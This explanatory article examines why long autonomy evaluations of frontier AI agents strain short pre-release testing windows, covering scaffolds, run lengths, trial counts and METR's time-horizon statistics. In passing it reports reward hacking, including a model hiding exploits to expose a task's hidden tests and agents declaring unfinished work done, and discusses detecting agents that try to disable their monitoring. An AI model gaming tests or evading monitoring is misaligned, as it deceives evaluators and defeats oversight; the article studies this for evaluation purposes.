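# Why multi-day tests of AI agents fit poorly into week-long testing windows

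## What an evaluator has to do before a model is released

Pre-release evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, much of this testing checks for abilities that could do serious harm. Evaluators include the developer's own staff and outside groups, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside evaluation as a way to confirm a developer's results and add independence and expertise.

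The testing window is the period when an evaluator has access to a model before a release decision or a release date. It often lasts one to four weeks. Some of the most important tests now give a model tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and those tests fit poorly into such a short period.

### Why the window opens late and closes early

At various points during training, a developer saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Later training can add or remove abilities, so tests of an early checkpoint may not describe the released model. Tests of a nearly finished checkpoint are the most useful, but that checkpoint exists only shortly before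 release. Opening the testing window a month earlier is therefore an imperfect way to give evaluators more time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in its last 20 business days that the tested version is no longer similar enough to the released one.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual cycle, in which evaluators test the model, the developer makes fixes, and evaluators test it again before the developer decides whether to release it. If a fix involves more training, it produces a new checkpoint, and some earlier results may no longer hold.

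The testing window ends on the release date, which the developer chooses. A longer window may delay the release, and it ties up staff who oversee outside evaluators. Those evaluators can do little about this, because their access depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the companies hold all the bargaining power. Both men work for organisations that warn about the risks of AI, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also reports that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. A developer's own evaluators can usually start sooner, but they face the same release date.

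### What autonomy evaluations are for

Autonomy evaluations measure what a model can do with little human help. A model that could complete a long project by itself might do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. It might also carry out most of a cyberattack for someone without the skill to mount one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) adds the risks that a model could develop weapons autonomously, or copy itself and adapt outside human control.

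Most of the tasks in these evaluations come from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. David Rein, a researcher at METR, gave two reasons in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in late September 2025. The dangers that most concern METR depend on skill in these fields, and a program can check whether code works far more easily than whether a story is good. He accepted the objection that developers also train models hardest in these fields, so the results may overstate a model's abilities elsewhere.

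The results help a developer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of ability. OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to advance AI research. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none reached High in self-improvement. Two weeks earlier, METR (2026) had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold. METR based this conclusion only partly on its own measurement, which it did not regard as robust. It also relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in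 AI progress.

Evaluators have to repeat their tests for each major release, because a finding that one model falls short of a threshold is weak evidence about a model released six months later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

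### Agents, tasks and runs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and seeing the result of each step before choosing the next. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step.

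The quality of this software affects the result a good deal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold. An evaluator who uses a poor scaffold may therefore report a weakness that the model does not have. Getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, scaffold and budget, is called elicitation.

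Kwa and colleagues describe a task that takes a skilled person about eight hours. The agent receives a Python program that tests trades against past market data. It has to make the program run about thirty times faster, without changing what the program does, by writing CUDA kernels, which are small programs for a graphics chip. An agent would probably start by reading the code and measuring which parts are slow. Then it would write a kernel, compile it and compare its output with the original's. If the outputs differ, the agent has to find out why, and the fix may undo some of the speedup.

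A long-horizon task takes an agent many dependent steps and would take a skilled person many hours or days. A large volume of work is not enough to make a task long-horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it measures new models, gives the example of a thousand separate maths problems that take an hour each. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish within the hour. People can't divide up the debugging of a complex system this way, because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

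A task suite is the set of tasks in one evaluation. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, including scoring, and the transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote, did and saw. The trial count is the number of runs on each task. It has to be higher than one because agents are inconsistent. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

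METR uses all these scores to calculate a model's time horizon. It measures each task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the agent's predicted chance of success at every task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. This measures how hard a task the agent can manage, but doesn't directly measure how long the agent takes, so a model with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours.

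Time horizons have grown quickly enough to strain the task suites used to measure them. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the best models at around 50 minutes. In June 2026 METR estimated around 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting attempts to cheat as failures, though the estimate was very uncertain. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1, which has too few tasks of that length. An evaluator needs longer tasks to find the limit of a stronger model, and these tend to take longer to run.

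A question-and-answer benchmark does not have this problem. The model answers each question in a single step and no question depends on another, so the evaluator can send thousands at once and have every score within hours. The shortest items in Kwa and colleagues' suite are of this type. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and a person can answer it in three seconds. But such a test cannot catch failures that appear only over many steps. Chen and colleagues list agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job done.

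### The steps in order

METR has described how it carries out a time-horizon evaluation. Other evaluators differ in the details, but the work falls into roughly this order:

1. Connect and smoke-test. The evaluator sets up access to the model, with access controls if it is not yet public, and deals with any unfamiliar behaviour of the API. A smoke test is a quick trial to see whether the setup works at all.

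2. Improve the scaffold. METR does this on a small "dev set" of tasks, separate from the tasks that count towards the result, so that it does not tune the scaffold to the test. It chooses a scaffold, watches the model use it and repairs whatever causes spurious failures. A spurious failure is a failed run whose cause is a fixable fault in the setup and not a limit of the model, such as a tool that returns its output in a form the model misreads.

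3. Make the main runs. METR launches six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all. Each has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes.

4. Check the transcripts. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review them. They are looking for cheating, also called reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests, as METR found. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

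5. Rerun what went wrong. Sometimes the infrastructure breaks in the middle of a batch, and sometimes a task turns out to be faulty and needs repair before any run on it means anything.

6. Analyse. The evaluator settles the final scores, including those of runs that reviewers have re-scored, and works out the time horizon and its margin of error.

7. Report. The developer needs at least a preliminary answer before it decides on release. Publication can take a further round of approval: METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report.

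METR estimates that the thousand main runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks in practice. Computing capacity explains only part of the difference. This is one organisation's experience with one kind of suite, and METR is trying to shorten the process.

Runs do not depend on one another, so an evaluator can do many in parallel. Suppose a suite needs 1,000 runs of ten hours each, or 10,000 hours in total. If the evaluator can do 50 runs at once, the suite takes 200 hours, which is more than eight days. With capacity for all 1,000 at once, it takes ten hours, and more capacity cannot shorten it further. The rounds of improvement and checking are harder to shorten because they have to follow one another. An evaluator cannot repair a fault before a run has exposed it, and cannot tell whether the repair worked until another run has got past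 the same point. If a task takes an agent two days and the scaffold needs three full rounds of work on it, six days pass before the main runs begin. Charnock and colleagues, in their January paper on external access, report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model, or rerun tests that failed.

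## How long a single attempt takes

Each repair to the scaffold has to wait for another run, so the length of a run determines how quickly the whole evaluation can proceed. Published figures on long tasks seldom include that length. Most give the hours a skilled person would need or the number of tokens the model used, and neither converts neatly into wall-clock time (the total time elapsed, including waiting).

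### Human hours and agent hours

METR measures a task's length in human hours by paying skilled contractors to do it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average is. The contractors start without any background, like new hires, so METR expects that a professional doing equivalent work in a familiar job would be faster. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

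Human working time can also understate how long an attempt takes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study of how much AI helps researchers, participants had eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. This is a saving in people's effort, and the attempt may take much longer in elapsed time if a participant leaves a script running over lunch.

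The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

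METR says agents are "typically several times faster" than people on the tasks the agents complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write working code on the first try and have less to look up. Many also write code faster. METR does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the setup and the company serving the model. As a rough guess from this evidence, an agent might take five to ten hours on a task that takes a person 27 hours.

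The guess also covers only successful runs. A failing agent may continue until it reaches its time limit, and the evaluator has to wait for that run too. A schedule based on how long successful runs take will probably allow too little time.

### Adding up the time in one run

A simple formula covers most of what happens on the clock:

**wall-clock time = steps × (generation time + tool time) + waiting for long jobs**

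Generation time is how long the model takes to write its next command, including any reasoning beforehand. Tool time is how long an ordinary command takes to run. Long jobs, such as training a model, need a separate term because one can take longer than hundreds of ordinary steps. The formula assumes that the agent waits while a long job runs. If it can do useful work in the meantime, the attempt takes less time than calculated.

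A run of 1,000 steps, each with 20 seconds of generation and 10 seconds of tool time, would take 8.3 hours. If the agent also has to train six models one after another, at two hours each, the total rises to 20.3 hours. The table shows how much time different improvements would save.

| Change | Length of run | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 hours | – |
| The model writes twice as fast | 17.6 hours | 14% |
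| The model writes instantly | 14.8 hours | 27% |
| Each training job takes half as long | 14.3 hours | 30% |
| All six training jobs run at once | 10.3 hours | 49% |

A faster model would save at most 5.6 of the 20.3 hours, because the rest isn't spent on generation. Running the training jobs at the same time would save the most, but in research the agent usually needs the result of one job to design the next.

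The 20 seconds of generation time is an assumption, and real models can be much slower. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first token and averaged 45 minutes per task. If an agent waited four minutes at each of 1,000 steps, generation alone would take about 67 hours. That is close to a worst case, since a model presumably thinks less about listing the files in a folder than about a hard exam question. Still, extra reasoning before each step adds up quickly over a long run.

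A better scaffold can also slow down each step. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a small model propose eight possible actions at each step and compare them in pairs before running one. The model's success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 50% to about 55%. By their estimate, the comparisons delayed each run by the time it takes to generate 26,600 tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, that is about nine minutes on a run of at most 64 steps, or at least eight seconds a step. The same delay per step would add more than two hours to a run of 1,000 steps. An evaluator who wants to see the model's full ability may have to accept longer runs.

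### From minutes to hours

Until recently, most tests of agents were short. Desai, Hu and colleagues, who built SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of much longer tasks, describe the usual tests as single code changes, small tickets and exercises of five to ten minutes. Even on Terminal-Bench, one of the harder sets of command-line tasks, the best agents finish most tasks within an hour. At 30 seconds a step, a run that reached the 64-step limit that Kang and colleagues set would take 32 minutes, if no command took unusually long. With runs this short, an evaluator can find a fault in the morning, repair it, and test several more repairs the same day.

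METR's older tasks, which include machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection, were longer but still manageable. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Even an agent working at human speed could have finished most of them within a working day.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 whole software projects, each of which would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a compiler for the programming language C. In another, it rewrites Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, whose reference version has about 216,000 lines of code. The researchers ran each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in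 more than 30% of its runs.

Each task has a time limit of two to ten hours. If the shortest limit goes with the shortest task and the longest with the longest, agents had between a twentieth and a fortieth of the time an expert would need. This does not show that an agent can do such work 20 times as fast as a person, because the ratio uses the time allowed and most agents failed. Desai and colleagues publish the limits but not the average length of a run.

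Many runs used all the time they had and may have needed more. The researchers classified 526 failures on ten of the tasks, and 165 of them (31%) were timeouts. In one of these, an agent had three hours to build a Java language server, a program that helps code editors analyze Java code. It was passing only 43% of the main checks when its time ran out.

More time would probably have helped some of these runs, but by no means all. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run, and that scaffold accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts that the researchers checked for such repetition. An evaluator who sees only that a run lasted ten hours cannot tell whether the agent was making steady progress or repeating itself.

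### Why token counts are a poor clock

The runs in SWE-Marathon used 27.2 million tokens on average. The median was only 7.6 million, because a few very large runs, one of 877.4 million tokens, pulled the average up. The model wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and nearly all the rest was text that the scaffold sent to it repeatedly, so a high token count doesn't mean the model spent days writing.

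This happens because a language model does not store previous steps by itself, so the scaffold resends the instructions and the history of the run each time it requests the next command. If every step adds 500 tokens, the history reaches 500,000 tokens after 1,000 steps, but the scaffold has sent about 250 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. In practice, scaffolds summarise or shorten the history before it outgrows what the model can process at once, which slows the growth.

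A model reads tokens much faster than it writes them, particularly when the provider has stored its earlier processing of the same text. Desai and colleagues report totals that imply a model wrote roughly 148,000 tokens in an average run. At 50 tokens a second, that takes about 50 minutes. In a run of several hours, the rest of the time would go to reading, running commands and waiting.

Token use also depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run with Terminus 2 and 4.8 million, twelve times as many, with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Runs that used the most tokens succeeded less often than those that used the fewest. When the researchers ranked the runs on each task by tokens, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. On one task, translating a robotics model from one programming framework to another, failed runs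 used about four times as many tokens as successful ones.

Evaluators can therefore predict how long runs will take more reliably by timing a few trial runs with the actual scaffold than by using someone else's token counts.

### When the agent spends its time waiting

Long jobs can make a project last much longer than ten hours. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent worked for about ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition network. The agent proposed a change, trained the network with it and measured the accuracy. If the accuracy improved, the agent built on the change. Otherwise it went back to the previous best version and tried something else.

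Over the ten weeks, the agent submitted about 150 training jobs to a shared computing cluster. The jobs used around 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). About 130 of the jobs ran for at least five minutes. Their median length was about two and a half hours, and the longest took around six days.

Ten weeks is 1,680 hours, so the agent submitted a job about every 11 hours on average. The gap between that and the median of two and a half hours includes the few very long jobs, time in the queue, the agent's own work, and any time lost while people changed its instructions. The agent's writing was probably a small part of the gap, because 40 of its 42 proposals in the first phase changed only the settings, which doesn't take a model long.

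The project could have gone faster if the agent had run several experiments at once. Safdar and Saadeldin ruled this out because it makes it harder to tell which change caused a result, and they accepted that the project would take longer. Some of the waiting was unavoidable anyway, because an agent that builds each experiment on the best version so far has to know which version that is.

The number of tokens the agent used did not show how long an attempt took. After submitting a job, the agent ended its turn, and an outside signal restarted it when the job left the queue, so it could wait six days without using any tokens. Partway through the first phase, the researchers added the instruction to end the turn, to stop the agent from checking the queue itself. A scaffold for long evaluations needs some arrangement like this, or an agent can use up much of its token budget checking whether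 a job has finished.

Small mistakes also cause longer delays when jobs have to queue. About 20 of the 150 jobs ran for less than five minutes, some because the agent had launched them with the wrong settings. These short jobs used almost no computing time, but a corrected job still has to wait in the queue. In a late experiment, a job crashed at startup, and the agent fixed the fault with one line but had to submit the job again.

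At the end of the project, Safdar and Saadeldin reasonably decided against a full-length training run to confirm the final design. The run would have taken another week on Nvidia H100 AI chips to check an improvement of 0.26 percentage points. A single job of that length would take up half of a two-week testing window.

This was one agent working on one problem, with no release date to meet. An evaluator with reserved computers would avoid most of the queueing, but the training would still take as long. It is hard to design a test of whether a model can do AI research without including some training.

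### What longer tasks mean for a fixed window

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the new set includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the older suite.

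These are human hours, so the effect on a testing window depends on how much faster the agent works. The next table extends the trend for 18 months at two assumed agent speeds. The first is four times a person's speed, in line with METR's "several times". The second is 20 times, the lower of the two ratios from SWE-Marathon's time limits.

| Months after November 2026 | Time horizon in human hours | One run, agent 4 times as fast | One run, agent 20 times as fast |
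|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 6 | 86 | 21 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 272 | 68 hours | 14 hours |
| 18 | 864 | 216 hours | 43 hours |

At the slower speed, a run at the limit of the model's ability would take nine days by May 2028. An evaluator with a two-week window could finish one such run but would not have time to fix a fault and try again. At the faster speed, the same run would take less than two days, which still allows only a few rounds of fixes. The slowest runs in a real evaluation would be longer than those in the table, since some tasks must be beyond the model's horizon.

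The table also assumes that agents keep the same speed advantage as tasks get longer, which could easily be wrong. The advantage could grow if developers find ways to serve models faster, or if models plan better and need fewer steps. But a two-hour training job takes two hours whoever starts it. If training takes up 12 of a task's 27 hours, an agent four times as fast at everything else would finish the other 15 hours of work in just under four, but the whole task would still take almost 16. Its overall advantage would fall from four times to 1.7. If longer tasks contain more training, the slower column may be too optimistic.

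The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with only a few timings and tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make them 2.3 times too high or too low. With an error of that size, the true value of the newest figure, 27 hours, could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

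For planning, the doubling time matters more. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size would make the nine-day run come only about four months earlier or later. ErnestScribbler points to a problem that could also affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. METR has not released the data needed to check this.

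## How many attempts are needed and how many can run at once

A single nine-day run would take up most of a two-week window. Evaluators usually need many runs, because an agent that fails a task may succeed on the next attempt even if nothing has changed.

### Why one attempt is weak evidence

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, includes a task about reimbursing expenses. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. An evaluator who ran each model only once could have ranked either one far ahead. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time, which is better evidence of a real limit than a single low score, although three runs are still few.

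An agent's results vary between runs because models generate text partly at random, and one different command early on changes what the agent sees afterwards. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not remove this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs by three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. With one run per task, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero.

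That figure is small because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 500 tasks. If individual tasks varied as much in a suite of 40, the standard deviation would be more than five points.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of this kind of data, which calculates how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per task, and a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the runs needed. Running each of 500 tasks 36 times would take 18,000 runs per model, which is infeasible if each run lasts many hours. However, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability can usually accept an error of several points.

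An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and user persona. The agent always passed 15, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose this variation, so a very strong or very weak model would probably have fewer mixed results.

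Whether the variation matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes two measures besides the average success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Suppose an agent succeeds at a cyberattack 20% of the time. A single run will probably fail, but an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Pass@k is therefore often the closer measure of misuse risk, while pass^k matters more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

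An evaluator with one run per task cannot work out either measure. An average of 50% could mean the agent always solves the same half of the tasks, or solves every task half the time. Retrying achieves nothing in the first case, but an attacker with ten tries would almost certainly succeed in the second.

### More tasks or more trials

Extra trials reduce only part of the error in a suite's average score. For a suite of n tasks with k trials on each:

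**variance of the mean score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × k)**

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task, and within-task variance measures how much its results differ when it repeats the same task. The standard error is the square root of the total, and the true average lies within about two standard errors of the measured score 95% of the time. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the work the evaluator cares about.

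The table below assumes a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10, which are reasonable for an agent that succeeds about half the time. With pass-or-fail scoring, the two variances for such an agent must add up to 0.25. The SWE-bench Verified results imply a within-task variance of at least 0.11. The GPT-5 agent that had mixed results on a third of METR's mid-length tasks would have a between-task variance of about 0.17 and a within-task variance of about 0.08, if it passed those tasks half the time.

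| Tasks | Trials per task | Total runs | Standard error | Standard error if only these tasks matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.061 | 0 |

With 40 tasks, running each task five times instead of once raises the number of runs from 40 to 200 but reduces the standard error by only 18%. If the agent scores 50%, the 95% interval narrows from 34–66% to 37–63%. Making the same 200 runs on only 20 tasks gives a larger standard error than running 40 tasks once each, because the repeated runs measure performance on those 20 tasks more precisely but give no information about tasks that the suite leaves out.

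Good long tasks are slow and expensive to make, so an evaluator with 40 of them can't produce 160 more during a testing window, even if 200 tasks with one trial each would seem preferable. Repeated trials also help to find faults in the setup. If an agent solves a task four times and crashes on the fifth, the crash is probably worth investigating.

The best balance between the number of tasks and the number of trials per task depends on the agent and the suite. If the agent in *AgentLens* passed its 16 mixed cases half the time, its within-task variance was about 0.125 and its between-task variance was 0.077. Running five trials per task instead of one would then reduce the standard error by 29%.

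Published error bars often leave out the differences between tasks. Desai and colleagues calculate the error bars for SWE-Marathon from the number of runs, treating all 100 runs by one agent as independent. For an agent with a 30% success rate, this gives a standard error of 0.046. But those runs cover only 20 tasks. If differences between tasks account for 60% of the variance, as in the table, the standard error of the agent's estimated success rate on similar software projects is about 0.085. The 0.046 figure would be right only if every task were equally hard for the agent.

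### When only these tasks matter

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the test. It may want to know whether a change to the scaffold improved results on its development set, or whether an agent can break into a replica of one particular network. The between-task term then drops out of the formula, which gives the last column of the table. Twenty tasks with ten trials each now estimate the average success rate as precisely as 40 tasks with five, and they give a more precise success rate for each task.

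Comparing two models on the same suite is an intermediate case. Some of the error cancels out because a task that is unusually hard for one model tends to be hard for the other too. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend in time horizons than in any single model's horizon. The error doesn't cancel completely because models differ in which tasks they can solve.

METR reran five models on a fixed set of tasks when it moved its evaluations to new software, which gives a rough measure of how much results change between runs. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 289 to 270 minutes, well inside the original interval of 104 to 1,285 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of these changes may be due to the software rather than chance. METR notes that its intervals overstate the variation between repeated runs of one suite, because they also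 allow for a different choice of tasks. The wide interval is the relevant one for a release decision, since people will use the model for work outside the suite.

### Behaviour that no run has shown

Evaluators also look for rare behaviour, such as an agent trying to disable its monitoring. If this happens in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no cases in n runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n.

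After 200 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If users then ran the model 100,000 times under similar conditions, they could see the behaviour 1,500 times. To lower this bound to 1%, the evaluator would need 300 clean runs. At 20 hours each, that is 6,000 run-hours, the total wall-clock hours of all runs.

The approximation is too pessimistic for very small numbers of attempts, but even by the exact calculation, an agent that fails a task five times out of five could have a true success rate as high as 45%.

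A run also counts only if the behaviour could occur in it. If only one task in a suite of 40 lets an agent tamper with its monitoring, five trials of the suite provide five relevant runs, not 200.

### How METR turns runs into a time horizon

The number of tasks limits the precision of METR's time horizon, just as it limits the precision of an average score. To calculate the time horizon, METR first reduces each run to a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, it sets a pass mark based on human performance, so an agent that gets most of the way to the mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

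METR (2026) gives the formula for its logistic curve in an analysis of its modelling assumptions. One can write it as:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. The suite has roughly 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

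METR calculates the margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having drawn a different sample:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, allowing the same family to come up more than once.
2. Draw tasks at random within each chosen family, and then runs within each chosen task.
3. Fit the curve to this new set of results and record the time horizon.
4. Repeat many times (10,000 in Kwa and colleagues' original study) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

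If a few long tasks decide the result, the time horizon will vary a lot with how often those tasks are drawn. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Its suite has no task longer than 30 hours. METR's published figures imply that Opus 4.6's predicted success rate was 80% at about 70 minutes, 50% at 12 hours, and still about 37% at 30 hours. With so few clear failures, METR could not set a tight upper limit on that length.

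Individual tasks therefore had a large influence on the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved it from 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to something like eight or 20 hours. That figure appears to predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

METR also recalculated the horizon without the 34 publicly available tasks, and it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. On one of these, Opus 4.5 had failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. More trials would have changed little, because each model's runs on that task all had the same result.

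Failures on easy tasks can also distort the estimated horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. A spurious failure on a trivial task can therefore make a strong model look stronger.

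The effective way to reduce this uncertainty is to add long tasks. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Extra trials could not have done this, because with the variances assumed earlier, six trials on each of 31 tasks already give a standard error of 0.073 for the average score on those tasks, and unlimited trials would lower it only to 0.070.

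But measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Meanwhile, models have kept improving. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

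### Can an evaluator run everything at once?

Independent runs can all start at the same time if there is enough capacity, so adding more of them raises the cost of the test but doesn't make it take longer.

A suite of 40 tasks with five trials each requires 200 runs, or 4,000 run-hours if each run lasts 20 hours. The elapsed time depends on the number of slots, meaning how many runs the evaluator can keep going at once.

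| Slots | Time for all 200 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 167 days |
| 50 | 80 hours |
| 60 | 80 hours |
| 100 | 40 hours |
| 200 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 20 hours |

Going from 50 slots to 60 saves no time in this example, because 200 runs still need four batches. Real runs differ in length, and each slot can start a new run as soon as it is free, so the extra ten slots would help somewhat. But if the longest run starts last, everyone has to wait for it while the other slots are empty. Evaluators can reduce this wait by first starting the runs they expect to take the longest.

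In the main runs, an evaluator with 200 slots can run five trials at once, in the same 20 hours as one, so it has little reason to cut trials to save time. But extra slots cannot shorten a nine-day run or the rounds of scaffold repair that must come before the main runs.

### What limits the number of slots

The number of runs an evaluator can have going at once depends mainly on access to the model, computers for the agents to work on, specialised chips and money.

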